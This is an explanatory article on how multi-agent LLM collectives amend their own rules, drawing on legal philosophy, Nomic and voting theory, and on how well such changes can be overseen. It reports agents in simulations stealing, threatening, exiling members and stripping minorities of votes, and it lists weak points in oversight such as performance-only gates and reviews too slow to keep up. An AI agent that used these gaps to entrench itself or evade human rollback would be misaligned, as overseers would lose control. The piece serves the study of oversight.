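# AI Agent Collectives That Change Their Own Rules: Stability and Oversight

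## What it means for a group of AI agents to change its own rules

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, reads a description of its situation, picks an action and carries it out through software tools, for example by sending a message, running code or moving money. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats this ability to act, with direct effects on connected systems, as the main difference between agents and earlier generative models, and describes a sharp rise in the deployment of agents during 2025. An agent collective is several such agents acting in a shared setting under common rules. The rules may set which agent does which job, how much each agent may take from a shared resource, or how the group makes decisions. Some collectives can rewrite their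 rules, including the rules for rewriting them. People who run such a collective need to know whether its rules will stay close to the original ones, and whether anyone outside it can follow and correct the changes.

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent system into its architecture (which agent hands work to which), the underlying models, the context each model reads (instructions and memory) and the tools it can use. A rule can be a sentence in the context or software that blocks a forbidden action. Both kinds occur in *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), which ran a simulated town for 15 days with ten agents at a time. The agents read that theft is a crime, but they still have a working tool for stealing. They cannot vote away from the town hall, because the software blocks the attempt whatever their reasoning. Amending a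 written ban therefore changes the instructions agents read, while amending the software changes what they can do.

### Object rules and amendment rules

Each of these towns began with a five-article constitution, the written set of rules a collective must follow. Article 2 requires every agent to take part in town hall votes. This is an object rule, which governs what agents may or must do. Article 1 contains an amendment rule, which governs how rules change. Under this rule, a proposal passes when at least 70% of all agents vote for it. Because proposals can revise the constitution, including Article 1, the agents could use the 70% rule to replace the rule itself. Lawyers and philosophers call this self-amendment.

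The distinction between acting under rules and changing them is older than language-model agents. *PolicyKit* (2020), a system for building governance into online communities, takes it from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and separates "platform" actions, such as posting a message, from "constitution" actions, such as changing a policy. In one of its examples of self-amendment, a member of a community that changes policies by majority vote proposes adding a quorum of ten voters to that voting rule.

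Even when a group separates its rules for ordinary decisions from its rules for changing them, the two affect each other in practice. Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, model a constitution as two voting rules, one for ordinary decisions and one for changing the first, and give an example from California. Until 2000, a school bond there needed two thirds of the vote, but a ballot initiative could change that requirement with a simple majority. Proposition 39 lowered it to 55% and passed with 53.4%, which would not have been enough to pass a school bond under either requirement.

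Here a weak amendment rule undid a strong ordinary one, but ordinary votes can also undermine a strong amendment rule. Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, warns that ordinary votes usually cover budgets, appointments and emergencies, and that whoever wins them can make a stricter amendment rule ineffective. Something similar is possible in the simulated fishery with five agents in Rehm (2026), *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* The agents pass laws by majority and cannot change the majority rule, but they can pass a law that exiles a member, which changes whose votes make up the majority.

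### A minimal model

Write the state of a collective as a pair (*r*, *a*), where *r* stands for all its object rules and *a* for its amendment rule. A proposal is another pair (*r*′, *a*′), which may replace the object rules, the amendment rule or both. Each agent votes 1 for the proposal or 0 against it. The amendment rule takes the list of votes *v* and returns 1 for "passed" or 0 for "failed". So:

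next state = (*r*′, *a*′) if *a*(*v*) = 1, and (*r*, *a*) otherwise.

The group counts votes under the old rule *a* even when the proposal is to abolish *a*. In Barbera and Jackson's model, by contrast, a second voting rule governs changes to the first and is itself fixed, though they acknowledge in a footnote that one could add a third rule for changing the second, and so on. The pair (*r*, *a*) needs no further rules because *a* also governs changes to itself.

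Suppose five agents, A to E, share a treasury. They need a majority vote to spend from it (part of *r*) and four votes to amend their rules (*a*).

| Step | Votes needed to amend | Proposal | Votes for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Lower the amendment threshold to 3 | A, B, C, D | Passes |
| 2 | 3 | Strip D and E of their votes | A, B, C | Passes |

Each step was lawful under the rules in force when the agents took it. But D voted for the lower threshold, which then allowed A, B and C to take away its vote without its approval. Under the original rule, A, B and C could not have stripped the other two agents of their votes in a single step, because they would have had only three of the four votes required.

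How far the slide continues depends on how the rule is worded. If the threshold stays at three votes, the slide stops here, because A, B and C each hold a veto. If the threshold is a majority of the members who still have a vote, two of the three can expel the third. The slide then stops at two members, because any decision needs both their votes.

D might agree to the first step because it expects to be on the winning side more often than not, and a lower threshold makes useful changes easier. If D looked one move further ahead, it would vote no. *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2012) studies this sort of foresight in general terms and finds that groups often resist changes that would raise efficiency because of the further changes those would set off. In their account, an arrangement can be stable because the alternatives are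 unstable. Far-sighted agents would keep the four-vote rule because the three-vote rule would not last.

The agents could also try entrenchment, which means making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules, or impossible to change. They might require all five votes to take away anyone's vote. But if four votes are enough to delete that requirement, A to D can delete it and then take away E's vote, so deleting the requirement must also take all five votes. Whether a rule can coherently protect itself in this way is an old legal puzzle. The puzzle led to Nomic, a game in which players move by changing the rules.

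### Three routes of change

In the worked example, *a* counts votes, but it could instead use a test score. Rules in practice can also change without any *a*.

The most familiar way for a group to change its rules is by a vote of its members, as in Rehm's fishery. In each round the agents catch fish, talk, and may write laws as short computer programs. A checker runs each valid proposal on a copy of the fishery, the agents see a summary of the effects, and a majority enacts or rejects it. An enacted law runs again every round. The members decide at ratification, the step at which a group accepts or rejects a proposed rule, which is distinct from drafting it. In the main runs, the agents enacted 531 of 2,171 proposals. Voting also leaves the fullest record, with the text of the law, the preview of its effects and the vote. However, Rehm, not the agents, chose the voting rule and the list of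 things a law may alter.

The second route is search by an outside optimiser. Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, used evolutionary search, in which a program varies candidate rule sets, tests them and keeps the better ones. They scored each society with the formula *S* = 0.5*P* + 0.3*V* − 0.2*C*, with a floor at zero, where *P* measures productivity, *V* the share of agents that survive and *C* the harm they do one another. The agents then had to live under the winning constitution without voting on it. The people who wrote the formula indirectly decided the rules, because a heavier weight on harm might have produced a different winner. Such a search can leave a list of candidates and scores, which shows that a rule scored well in the tests, but a reader has to work out separately why it did.

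Rule change through unwritten habit is the hardest kind to identify. In Emergence World, an agent named Kade, running on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, broke no rule in 1,826 actions in a town where every agent ran on that model. In a town with a mix of models, another agent twice burned down Kade's home, and Kade threatened the arsonist once and stole from it twice. These were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions there, a tiny change. Agents running on Grok showed a larger change in the opposite direction, breaking rules in 4.6% of their actions in an all-Grok town and 0.4% in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues call this pattern normative drift, though they report one representative run per town and offer it as an illustration. More broadly, drift is gradual change in behaviour or rules that nobody explicitly approved as a whole. The wording of the ban on theft was the same on the last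 day as on the first, and nobody decided to change how it worked in practice. An observer has to infer that change from the raw log of actions, which is the only record.

Real systems mix the routes. In *Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (Hwang, Choi and Lee, 2026), teams of agents revise their roles, their instructions and a shared constitution between batches of tasks. Depending on the experiment, the whole team or only its chairman may propose a revision. Every revision then faces a gate, a test that a change must pass before it takes effect or is kept. The agents do not control this test. The old team and the revised team solve the same 20 problems, and the software reverts the revision if the revised team does clearly worse.

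### Four meanings of stability

"Stable" can refer to any of four properties of a collective's rules, and the rules can have one without the others.

Stability can mean that a rule survives a vote on itself. Gafni calls a rule self-maintaining if no rival can replace it in a vote counted under that same rule. The four-vote rule of the worked example failed this test at step 1. Stability can also mean that amendments eventually stop changing the pair (*r*, *a*), or that outcomes stay good when conditions change, such as when the fish stock shrinks or a new kind of agent joins. Engineers often want something narrower, that every change preserves the declared invariants, which are conditions that every version of the rules must satisfy.

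The example of the five agents shows how these properties differ, because the group can keep three of the four and still be ruined. Suppose their one declared invariant is that spending never exceeds the money in the treasury. Both amendments respect it, although two members lose their votes. Afterwards A, B and C must all agree to any change, and suppose that no proposal pleases all three. Their rule now survives every vote on itself, and the amendments have stopped. Then the treasury's income halves. Somebody's budget has to shrink, but whoever would lose by it vetoes the change. The treasury runs down to zero but never below it, so the invariant still holds.

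A group can also do well without settled rules. A fishing collective, for example, could reset its catch limit every week to match the stock and never run out of fish. In a rough real counterpart from Emergence World, the town whose agents all ran on Claude added 32 articles to its constitution in 15 days and kept all ten members alive. The towns running on Grok and on GPT-5-mini added none, and every agent in them died. Because the towns ran on different models, these results are not evidence that amending keeps agents alive, but they do show that one can infer little about a group's health from its rules staying unchanged.

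Niranjani and colleagues tested how a fixed set of rules performed when conditions changed. In their public goods game, agents put tokens into a common pool, the game multiplies the pool, and everyone shares the result. The search produced its constitution with the multiplier at 1.5, and one of the rules was to contribute all ten tokens every round. The researchers then cut the multiplier to 0.75, so six agents who obeyed the rule turned 60 tokens into 45 each round. The constitution scored about 0.47 before the change and 0.477 after, but agents who wrote their own rules by vote, and could see the new multiplier, reached 0.536. The unchanged constitution went from the best of the three arrangements tested to the worst.

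*Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026), from the AI laboratory of the bank Santander, gives the clearest formal statement of invariants. In the study, six language-model evaluators can revise the procedure by which they jointly accept or reject technical proposals. A revised procedure takes effect only if it satisfies the invariants, which include that every decision ends in finite time and leaves an audit trail; otherwise the old procedure stays. The evaluators made one such revision, which satisfied the invariants and raised the number of accepted proposals from two to three out of six. One revision cannot show whether a long series would settle down, and de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz do not claim that it does.

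### Oversight

Oversight of a collective is the ability to see a rule change, judge it, stop it and undo it. A system can be strong in one of these abilities and very poor in another.

Reviewers can see rule changes mostly through logs, and both Emergence World and the Santander procedure keep thorough ones. Judging a change takes more than logs. The preview in Rehm's fishery runs a new law against the current state of the lake, so a clause that will expel somebody only in a future crisis has no visible effect on the day of the vote. A reviewer who relied on the preview would approve the law without knowing that it could expel anyone.

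To stop a change, someone needs time to review it before it takes effect and a test that detects the changes worth stopping. Votes and searches allow that time, but habits don't, because they change without a proposal that anyone could veto. The gate that Hwang and colleagues built tests only for performance, and it reverts a revision only when performance clearly drops. For example, a team that used to solve 10 of the 20 problems keeps its new rules unless it now solves 8 or fewer. The gate would therefore accept a revision that gave all authority to one agent without changing the score.

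A rollback restores an earlier version of the rules. In the worked example, D and E can no longer vote for one, so under the collective's own rules only A, B and C can bring the old rules back. For rollback to be useful, someone whose power does not come from *a* must therefore control it. Rollback also restores only the text of the rules. It cannot recover money already spent or bring back an agent that a town hall vote in Emergence World has permanently deleted.

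Speed makes all four harder. The agents of the Claude town ratified twelve measures within their first simulated day, and Akkil and colleagues argue that continuous human review cannot keep up with agents without slowing them to human pace, which defeats the purpose of using them. To save time, people could review only changes to amendment rules, which ought to be rare, and leave object rules to automatic checks, but some object rules also change who votes on later rules. An exile law in Rehm's fishery would be one example, and under this scheme nobody would have looked at it.

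## Rules for changing rules: the legal puzzle and formal agent protocols

In the worked example, four of five agents used a four-vote amendment rule to replace that rule with a three-vote one. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross, who gave the argument its fullest form in 1969, held that no rule can validly authorise its own replacement in this way. If Ross was right, the three-vote rule was void, and so was the later decision that stripped D and E of their votes.

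### Ross's argument and the replies to it

Suber (1990) examines the argument at book length in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment*. The version below is from Suber's chapter *Self-Application*, restated with the five agents' numbers.

1. The current rule makes a change valid if, and only if, at least four agents vote for it.
2. Four agents have voted for a new rule, which makes a change valid if, and only if, at least three agents vote for it.
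3. So the new rule is valid.
4. The two rules contradict each other, because a proposal with exactly three votes is invalid under the old rule and valid under the new one.
5. The conclusion that the new rule is valid therefore contradicts the premise it came from, and no valid inference from consistent premises can do that.
6. A change to the law is valid only if it follows, by valid inference, from law already in force. So this change is void.

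Suber thinks the puzzle remains even if the two rules never applied at the same time. The new rule gets its authority from the old one, so any argument that the new rule is valid must include the old one as a premise.

Ross's second objection was that rules that refer to themselves are meaningless. For example, the sentence "This very statement is false" never specifies a definite statement that could be false. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that a clause such as "nothing in this section may change, including this sentence" has a definite meaning because it also refers to other sentences. Ross then narrowed his objection to sentences that refer only to themselves. The narrower objection doesn't apply to amendment rules, because they also govern other rules.

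Hart's more important reply challenges the assumption that legal change is a kind of deduction. As Suber reports in *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change*, Hart objected that a legislature introducing a new rule is not making an inference, so it is unclear how a principle of logic could invalidate its action. In Hart's account, law ultimately rests on acceptance by the officials who apply it and the people who live under it.

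Suber agrees with Ross that using an amendment clause to amend itself is contradictory, but denies that the contradiction matters. By January 1981, 35 of the 50 American states had directly amended the amendment clause of their current constitution, and Suber found no court that had struck down such a change on logical grounds. Ross's view also implies that no law is valid, because if every valid law must follow from an earlier valid one, the chain can never start. Suber concludes that what people and officials accept as law is law, even when the way it was made is self-contradictory.

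This answer is more useful to historians than to designers, because acceptance can come late. Hart observed that courts sometimes decide a basic constitutional question first and acquire the authority to decide it afterwards, once everyone has accepted the decision. Someone building an agent collective wants to know beforehand whether an amendment will be accepted.

Ross had another explanation for the amendments that plainly do happen. He supposed that every constitution rests on an unwritten rule that nobody can change: obey the authority that the amendment clause sets up until that authority names a successor, then obey the successor, and so on. Suber objects that wanting to avoid a contradiction is no evidence that such a rule exists.

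### What happens when software runs the rules

Suber suggests that a game, with nearly all its rules written out, might fit Ross's deductive picture better than real law does. Software's rules are even more explicit, but it avoids the paradox because a program overwrites the old rule instead of deducing the new one from it. The line "x = x + 1" is false as an equation but works as an instruction, because the computer reads the old value of x and then stores a new one. An amendment that lowers a voting threshold from 4 to 3 works the same way. The program checks that the votes meet the stored threshold of 4, then stores 3. At the next vote it reads 3 and does not check where the number came from.

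The two rules also stop contradicting each other once each has a date. "Monday's proposals need four votes" and "Tuesday's proposals need three" are compatible. Suber concedes in his notes to the book that a logic with times built in may dissolve the paradox. He adds that it would not do so for anyone who still insists that each rule be derived from an earlier one, but a program doesn't require that derivation.

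The old and new versions of a rule can both apply at once when many separate devices enforce the rules. *A Formal Specification of Dynamic Protocols for Open Agent Systems* (Artikis, 2010) describes earlier work by Serban and Minsky on such systems. A change takes time to reach every device, and during this "convergence period" some devices apply the old version and others the new. A proposal with three votes could then pass on one device and fail on another. Constitutions can overlap too. In 1968, Georgia voters ratified a new constitution and several amendments to the old one at the same election, and the new constitution absorbed those amendments.

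Ross's unwritten rule describes such a program rather well, though it is far-fetched as a theory of law. The program has a loop that fetches whatever amendment rule is in memory and applies it. Votes change the memory but not the loop. If the agents can edit the loop too, then another program runs the loop, and a person with the password to the server is at the end of the chain. The outcome then depends on that person's acceptance, because they can let a result stand or restore a backup. Acceptance also matters wherever a rule exists only as a sentence that agents read. No program executes the sentence, so a new version is in force to the extent that the agents follow it.

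### Nomic

Suber invented the game Nomic to show a system of rules that can change every one of its own rules, and researchers have since had language models play it. In his commentary on *Nomic*, Suber describes a dispute over whether players should be able to change Rule 101, which obliges them to obey the rules. A German philosopher wrote to him that this rule belonged outside the game, where no move could change it. Suber disagreed. He included Rule 101 so that players could repeal it, and if they do, "they deserve what they get."

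The game starts with 29 rules. Rules 101 to 116 are called "immutable" and Rules 201 to 213 "mutable". On each turn a player proposes one rule change, everybody votes on it, and the player throws a die for points. The first player to reach 100 points wins. Players can enact, amend or repeal mutable rules. Immutable rules are harder to change, because players must first vote to make a rule mutable, or "transmute" it, and then amend it in a separate vote. When a mutable rule conflicts with an immutable one, the immutable rule prevails.

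Making an immutable rule mutable takes a unanimous vote. Ordinary changes also need unanimity at first, but this requirement drops to a simple majority after the second full round of turns unless the players have amended it by then. Once a simple majority is enough, players who vote against a successful proposal get 10 points each. A player whose proposal fails loses 10 points.

The drop itself changes the rules, and nobody votes on it when it happens. Steve (1997), a player of the online game Agora Nomic, pointed out that the initial definition of a rule change leaves open whether rules may change only through proposals or also through the effect of other rules. This matters for agent collectives because a reviewer who reads only the proposals would miss a timer that somebody wrote into a rule months earlier.

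The immutable rules protect players well until the players agree to weaken them. Rule 105 gives everyone a vote, and no majority can take a vote away while that rule is immutable. Rule 109, which requires unanimity for transmutation, is also immutable. But if the players find unanimity tiresome and all agree to make Rule 109 mutable, a simple majority can then rewrite it to allow transmutation by majority vote, transmute Rule 105, and take away everyone else's vote. A player who carelessly votes to make Rule 109 mutable can permanently lose their veto, as D did in the worked example.

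Under Rule 114, changing the rules must never become completely impermissible. Hart distinguishes two kinds of unlimited lawmaking power: a "continuing" power can do anything except permanently limit itself, while a "self-embracing" power can do that as well. Rule 114 seems to make the players' power continuing, but they can transmute the rule and then repeal it, and Suber leaves them to find out whether they can then end the power to amend altogether. In software they easily could, unless something forbids it. Four of the five agents in the worked example could install an amendment rule that returns "failed" whatever the votes, and no later vote could remove it.

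Nomic also has rules for disputes and deadlocks. If players disagree about whether a move is legal, the previous player acts as judge, and only a unanimous vote of the other players can overrule the judgment. If further play becomes impossible, or if a move seems equally legal and illegal, Rule 213 makes the first player unable to complete a turn the winner. A player can therefore win by getting the others to adopt a rule with a paradox they haven't noticed. This is fun in a game, but it would be a terrible incentive in a collective that manages money. Rule 213 also relies on people to recognize that play has stopped and agree on who won. A program that reaches a state its designers didn't foresee may crash or do something arbitrary, unless they gave it a fallback such as rollback to the last working version.

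Suber warned players about putting the bookkeeping into a program. Where a rule is vague, the programmer has to choose an interpretation, which is a decision that belongs to the players. Even renumbering the rules or working out whose turn it is can involve such choices. And if the program is harder to change than the rules, it slows amendments.

### Why entrenchment fails in two steps

The US Constitution provides that no state shall lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent, but it does not expressly protect this provision from repeal. In *Omnipotence and Immutability*, Suber asks whether an ordinary amendment could repeal the provision, so that a second amendment could reduce a state's Senate votes against its will. The provision could be read as implicitly protecting itself, but Suber provisionally assumes that a clause that does not expressly protect itself can be repealed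 by ordinary amendment.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose an ordinary amendment takes *m* votes, changing the protected rule takes *e* votes, and repealing the protection takes *q* votes. A group that sticks together can change the rule directly with *e* votes, or it can repeal the protection with *q* votes and then change the rule with *m*. The number of votes that really protects the rule is therefore

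min(*e*, max(*q*, *m*)).

For the five agents' protected voting rights, *m* = 4 and *e* = 5, so the protection holds against four agents only if *q* is also 5.

*Self-Governing Multi-Agent Systems* (Pitt and Mertzani, 2024), a set of lecture slides, gives a satirical example from the "Republic of Absurdistan". An Act there allows a minister to make any regulations the minister considers appropriate, except those that impose taxes, apply retrospectively or create certain crimes. The last clause allows the regulations to do anything an Act of Parliament could do, including modify this Act. The minister can therefore remove the ban on taxes and then impose a tax.

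Alabama's justices accepted similar reasoning in 1955. The state's constitution bases representation in the legislature on population and bars any amendment from changing this. Suber calls the ban the most explicit entrenching language in any American constitution, yet the justices held that an amendment could repeal it.

Suber's *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself* describes a messier case in New Mexico, whose constitution allows changes to its main amendment procedure only through a special convention. In 1970 the attorney general advised that an ordinary amendment could repeal this restriction, though voters rejected the repeal each time they voted on it. Meanwhile, the procedure may have changed indirectly. It allowed legislators to propose amendments at "any regular session", but an ordinary amendment to a different article then limited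 what they could consider in even-numbered years. One attorney general concluded that this had amended the protected procedure by implication. The next agreed that legislators could propose amendments only in odd-numbered years, but argued that the procedure had always meant this. Legislators still proposed eight amendments in 1970, an even-numbered year.

A programmer who locks the text of one rule runs the same risk. Locking the rule "four members must agree to an amendment" gives little protection if the definition of "member" can still be changed.

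### Artikis's dynamic protocols

Another way to protect an amendment rule is to put it on a level above the decisions it governs. Artikis developed this approach for "open" systems, in which competing parties write the agents and cannot inspect the internals of each other's agents. The work is much older than language-model agents, and its rules are formulas in a logical language called C+.

In the example, several agents share one resource, such as a processor, and a chair decides who may use it next. Agents can change three parts of the sharing rules while the system runs:

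- how the chair picks the next user, with four options that include first come, first served and a random draw;
- how many times in a row the same agent may get the resource (three, six or nine);
- whether a user may run any type of job or only the type named in its request.

These options give 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible rule sets. The sharing rules are the "object" protocol, at level 0. Changing them takes a vote at level 1, the "meta" protocol. Changing the majority required at level 1 takes a vote at level 2. Designers can add more levels, but the top level's rules are always fixed. In the example, the top level is level 2, which always requires a 75% majority.

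A change to the sharing rules goes through these stages:

1. An agent proposes a new rule set. The system ignores the proposal unless the agent has the *power* to make it. The agent must be an ordinary user and not the chair, the proposal must differ from the current rules, no vote on that level may be in progress, and the proposed rules must have certain properties that designers can check in advance. Three of the 24 rule sets fail the check because they are inconsistent in a sense: they give priority to agents that request one type of job and then let those agents run another.
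2. A second user must support the proposal. If nobody objects, it takes effect without any vote.
3. If somebody objects, the two sides argue their case and the users vote. Users under sanction for breaking rules have no vote.
4. The chair counts the votes and declares the result. If the proposal has carried, this declaration replaces the stored rules.

Artikis adds two tests of whether a proposal is a good idea. The first measures how far the proposed rules are from the current ones. Designers give each option a number, and the distance between rule sets *p* and *q* can then be a weighted sum of the differences:

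*d*(*p*, *q*) = Σ *w*ᵢ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|.

The second estimates the utility *U* of the system under the new rules, based for instance on how long agents wait for the resource. An agent has *permission* to propose the new rules if the distance is within a set limit and *U* either reaches a set minimum or is higher than under the current rules. If utility under the current rules is below the minimum, agents have a duty to propose a permitted change.

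A proposal has no effect if the agent lacks the power to make it. If the agent has power but lacks permission, it receives a sanction for proposing, but the proposal still goes ahead and becomes the rule if it wins the vote. The tests of distance and utility therefore don't block any proposals. Artikis chose this deliberately, arguing that hard blocks make a system rigid, may discourage agents from joining, and can malfunction anyway.

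Another limitation of the distance test is that it slows drift without capping it, because it measures each change from the current rules and not the original ones. Suppose each option differs by 1 from the next and agents may move only a distance of 1 at a time. They can then go from one corner of the space of rule sets to the opposite corner in six permitted steps, by changing the job rule once, the repeat limit twice and the method of choosing users three times. A limit measured from the original rules would cap the total change, but it would also stop the agents from adapting when conditions had changed a lot. Artikis wanted gradual change, so the lack of a cap is a problem only for someone who wants the rules to stay near the original ones.

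### A run in which the safeguards give way

Artikis illustrates the system with a chair and six users. The starting rules allocate the processor first come, first served, and require a 75% majority at both voting levels. Users 3 and 5 want a random draw because it may get them the processor sooner. They first try to change the voting rule.

| Proposal | Level of vote | Majority needed | For | Against | Result |
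|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the majority needed at level 1 | 2 | 75% | Users 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | User 1 | Carried, 83% |
| Choose the next user at random | 1 | Over 50% | Users 3, 4, 6 | Users 1, 2 | Carried, 60% |

User 5 was not allowed to propose the random draw, because the draw's expected utility was below the minimum and lower than that of the current rules. User 5 therefore lost its vote, and the proposal passed without it. Under the old 75% rule, the proposal would have failed even with User 5's support, since four votes out of six is only 67%. Like agent D, User 2 had voted for the lower threshold and was then outvoted because of it.

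The lower threshold passed the utility test because the test scored that rule by itself, not what it would make possible one vote later. The high threshold fixed at level 2, the top level, then made it harder for the losers to reverse the change at level 1. If all six users have a vote, five must agree to restore the 75% requirement.

Through sanctions, a change to the ordinary rules can also change who votes, much as an exile law does in Rehm's fishery. If a majority forbids a type of job that its opponents often run, any who keep running it lose their votes.

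Artikis used a program called the Causal Calculator to check properties of the system across all the relevant states or transitions. Artikis confirmed that under one of the stricter rule sets, users may run only the type of job they asked for, and found no state in which an agent is both obliged and forbidden to propose a change. The checks also showed that when a chair with the power to do so declares a proposal carried, the rules one level down always change. In some of those cases the new rules fell below the minimum utility, so the agents immediately had a duty to propose something else.

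These checks show that the mechanism is consistent. They do not test how well it works over a long series of amendments, for example whether the rules stabilize or whether a minority keeps its access to the processor. Artikis chose the distance and utility limits arbitrarily and wrote the users' moves as an illustration, so the run shows that such a takeover is possible but not how often agents would attempt one.

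### Do more levels help?

Artikis's levels avoid Ross's paradox because no rule is used to change itself. Level 2 changes level 1, and nothing changes level 2. But this top level is much like Ross's unchangeable rule, except that it is written down. The agents cannot question its 75% requirement within the system, because a designer set it. Adding a level 3 would let them revisit that number, but level 3 would raise the same problem. However many levels are added, the top one can be questioned only from outside the system, by the people who run the program and can accept or reject what it does.

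More levels do not necessarily give more protection either. Let *t*₁ be the number of votes needed at level 1, *t*₂ the number at level 2, and so on up to *t*ₖ, with the same agents voting at every level. A group of fixed size that can win at any one level can lower the threshold on the level below until it can win there too, and then carry on down. To control the ordinary rules it needs only

min(*t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₖ)

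votes. Putting a new level on top therefore never makes the ordinary rules safer from such a group, and makes them less safe if the new level requires fewer votes than the rest. What could help is a level with different voters, such as human supervisors who do not compete for the processor.

### Who counts as a citizen

Pitt and Mertzani, of Imperial College London, work on simulated agent communities that govern themselves. Their SimDemopolis is based on a thought experiment by the political theorist Josiah Ober, in which a community gets the benefits of cooperation without submitting to a ruler or a small ruling group. Agents linked in a social network play repeated rounds of a resource-sharing game and occasionally make decisions about the rules. Pitt and Mertzani borrowed Nomic's division into mutable and immutable rules, and suggest that keeping the rules for enacting and repealing laws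 immutable restrains would-be autocrats.

Some problems in these simulations arose without any change to the written rules. One rule required agents to share official roles equally. Agents got around it by refusing roles or refusing to give them up, and a procedure for minor claims dealt with these violations. In another version, the best-connected agent made itself director and filled the other roles from its own contacts. Pitt and Mertzani found that the participation rule alone could neither prevent nor correct this.

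The MalDemopolis simulation makes the citizenship rule mutable. All the agents prefer not to live under a tyranny, but they are also split into two types with opposed preferences. They first play a game over goods that favour one type or the other, and then an "elimination" game. With equal numbers and a quorum of 0.6, the two types won 51% and 49% of the time. With a split of 51 to 49, the larger type won 90% of the time. Raising the quorum to 0.66 did not help the smaller type, which then won only 5% of the time.

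The simulation shows that a small lead can be enough for a majority to exclude a minority, but not that agents would do so of their own accord, because the designers built the hostility in. One plausible reason a small lead is enough is that each exclusion raises the majority's share of the remaining votes, which makes the next exclusion easier. Pitt and Mertzani conclude that a community should keep questions of citizenship separate from disputes over resources. An immutable citizenship rule would do this, provided that the rule for transmuting it is also immutable.

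### Rules revised by a supervisor

In run-time norm revision, a supervising program monitors the system and changes the rules when they fail to achieve the designers' goals. The agents have no say in the changes. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) defines the terms but reports no experiments. A norm has four parts: a condition under which it applies, an obligation or prohibition, a deadline, and a sanction. A revision is a relaxation if fewer possible courses of events violate the norms afterwards, and a strengthening if more do. Any other revision is an alteration, and its effects are harder to predict.

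One example is a 10 km road where self-driving cars are fined €10,000 for exceeding 15 km/h. The designer wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes on the road, but at 15 km/h the trip takes at least 40 minutes, so every car that obeys the norm misses that goal. Raising the limit to 20 km/h allows a 30-minute trip. Applying the old limit only to the first half of the road also works, if cars then drive the second half at 20 km/h or more. Applying the old limit only in heavy traffic helps when traffic is lighter.

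The supervisor could also keep the speed limit but cut the fine to €5, so that more cars exceed the limit. Anyone comparing the prohibition before and after would see no change in its wording, even though the cars would behave quite differently.

*Runtime Norm Revision using Bayesian Networks*, by Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, proposes a supervisor that revises norms when enforcing them seems not to work. *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences* (2019), by the same researchers, describes a program that adjusts sanctions. The program learns from the running system how obeying or breaking a norm relates to the designers' objectives, and combines this with some knowledge of what the agents prefer. In a traffic simulator, this approach settled on a solution faster than methods that did not use this information. *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent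 Systems* (2022), by Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, addresses how to revise conditional norms from data.

Ross's puzzle does not arise here, because the norms never authorise their own revision. The designers give the supervisor its authority and choose its objectives, and the agents cannot vote to correct a bad choice. If the only objective is to get cars off the road within 35 minutes, a €5 fine that leads them to speed counts as a success.

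## Voting theory: which decision rules survive a vote on themselves

Ross asked whether a rule can validly authorise its own replacement. Economists who study voting assume it can, and ask when voters would vote to replace it. This depends on what voters expect of future decisions, which rival rules they may propose, and how they vote when a change makes no difference to them.

### The formal test

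Gafni starts with a group that uses one rule *f* for everything, so *f* is both the rule for ordinary decisions and the amendment rule. As in the minimal model, it turns a list of votes *v* = (*v*₁, …, *v*ₙ), each 1 or 0, into a result of 1 or 0. The voters don't yet know which motions will come up, but they share a belief about how likely each pattern of votes is. Each voter judges a rule by how often its outcome will match their own preference:

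*u*ᵢ(*f*) = Pr[*f*(*v*) = *v*ᵢ].

When someone proposes a rival rule *g*, voter *i* votes for it if *u*ᵢ(*g*) > *u*ᵢ(*f*) and against it if *u*ᵢ(*g*) < *u*ᵢ(*f*). The group applies the incumbent rule *f* to the resulting list of votes *c*, so *g* replaces *f* only if *f*(*c*) = 1. The rule *f* is self-maintaining if *f*(*c*) = 0 for every rival the group is allowed to consider.

Gafni considers two assumptions about voters for whom the two rules are equally good. Under status-quo tie-breaking, they vote against the change. Under worst-case tie-breaking, they may vote either way, and *f* passes the test only if no combination of their votes could get it replaced. Status-quo tie-breaking seems reasonable for a single vote, but over a long series of votes, ties will probably be broken in every possible way.

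### Three voters and a fair coin

Suppose A, B and C each favour a motion with probability 1/2, independently of one another. Under majority rule, A loses only when B and C both disagree with A, which happens a quarter of the time, so A's match probability is 3/4. Under unanimity, A always gets its way when it opposes a motion. When A supports a motion, it gets its way only if B and C do too, which has probability 1/4. A's overall match probability is therefore 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/4) = 5/8. The same method gives the rest of the table.

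| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Unanimity | 5/8 | 5/8 | 5/8 |
| A and B must both agree; C has no say | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| A must agree, plus B or C | 7/8 | 5/8 | 5/8 |
| A decides alone | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Unanimity fails the test because all three voters do better under majority rule, so they agree unanimously to switch. Gafni compares this to the European Union, where the Treaty of Lisbon moved many policy areas from unanimity to qualified majority voting. A government that gives up its veto loses some votes, but other governments can no longer veto proposals it supports.

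Whether majority rule survives a vote against the two-voter rule depends only on how A and B vote when indifferent. C votes against the change, while A and B get 3/4 under either rule. If A and B vote no, majority rule survives. If they both vote yes, the change passes two to one and C loses its say.

Dictatorship survives any challenge. A already gets its way every time, every other rule would give it less, and only A's vote counts.

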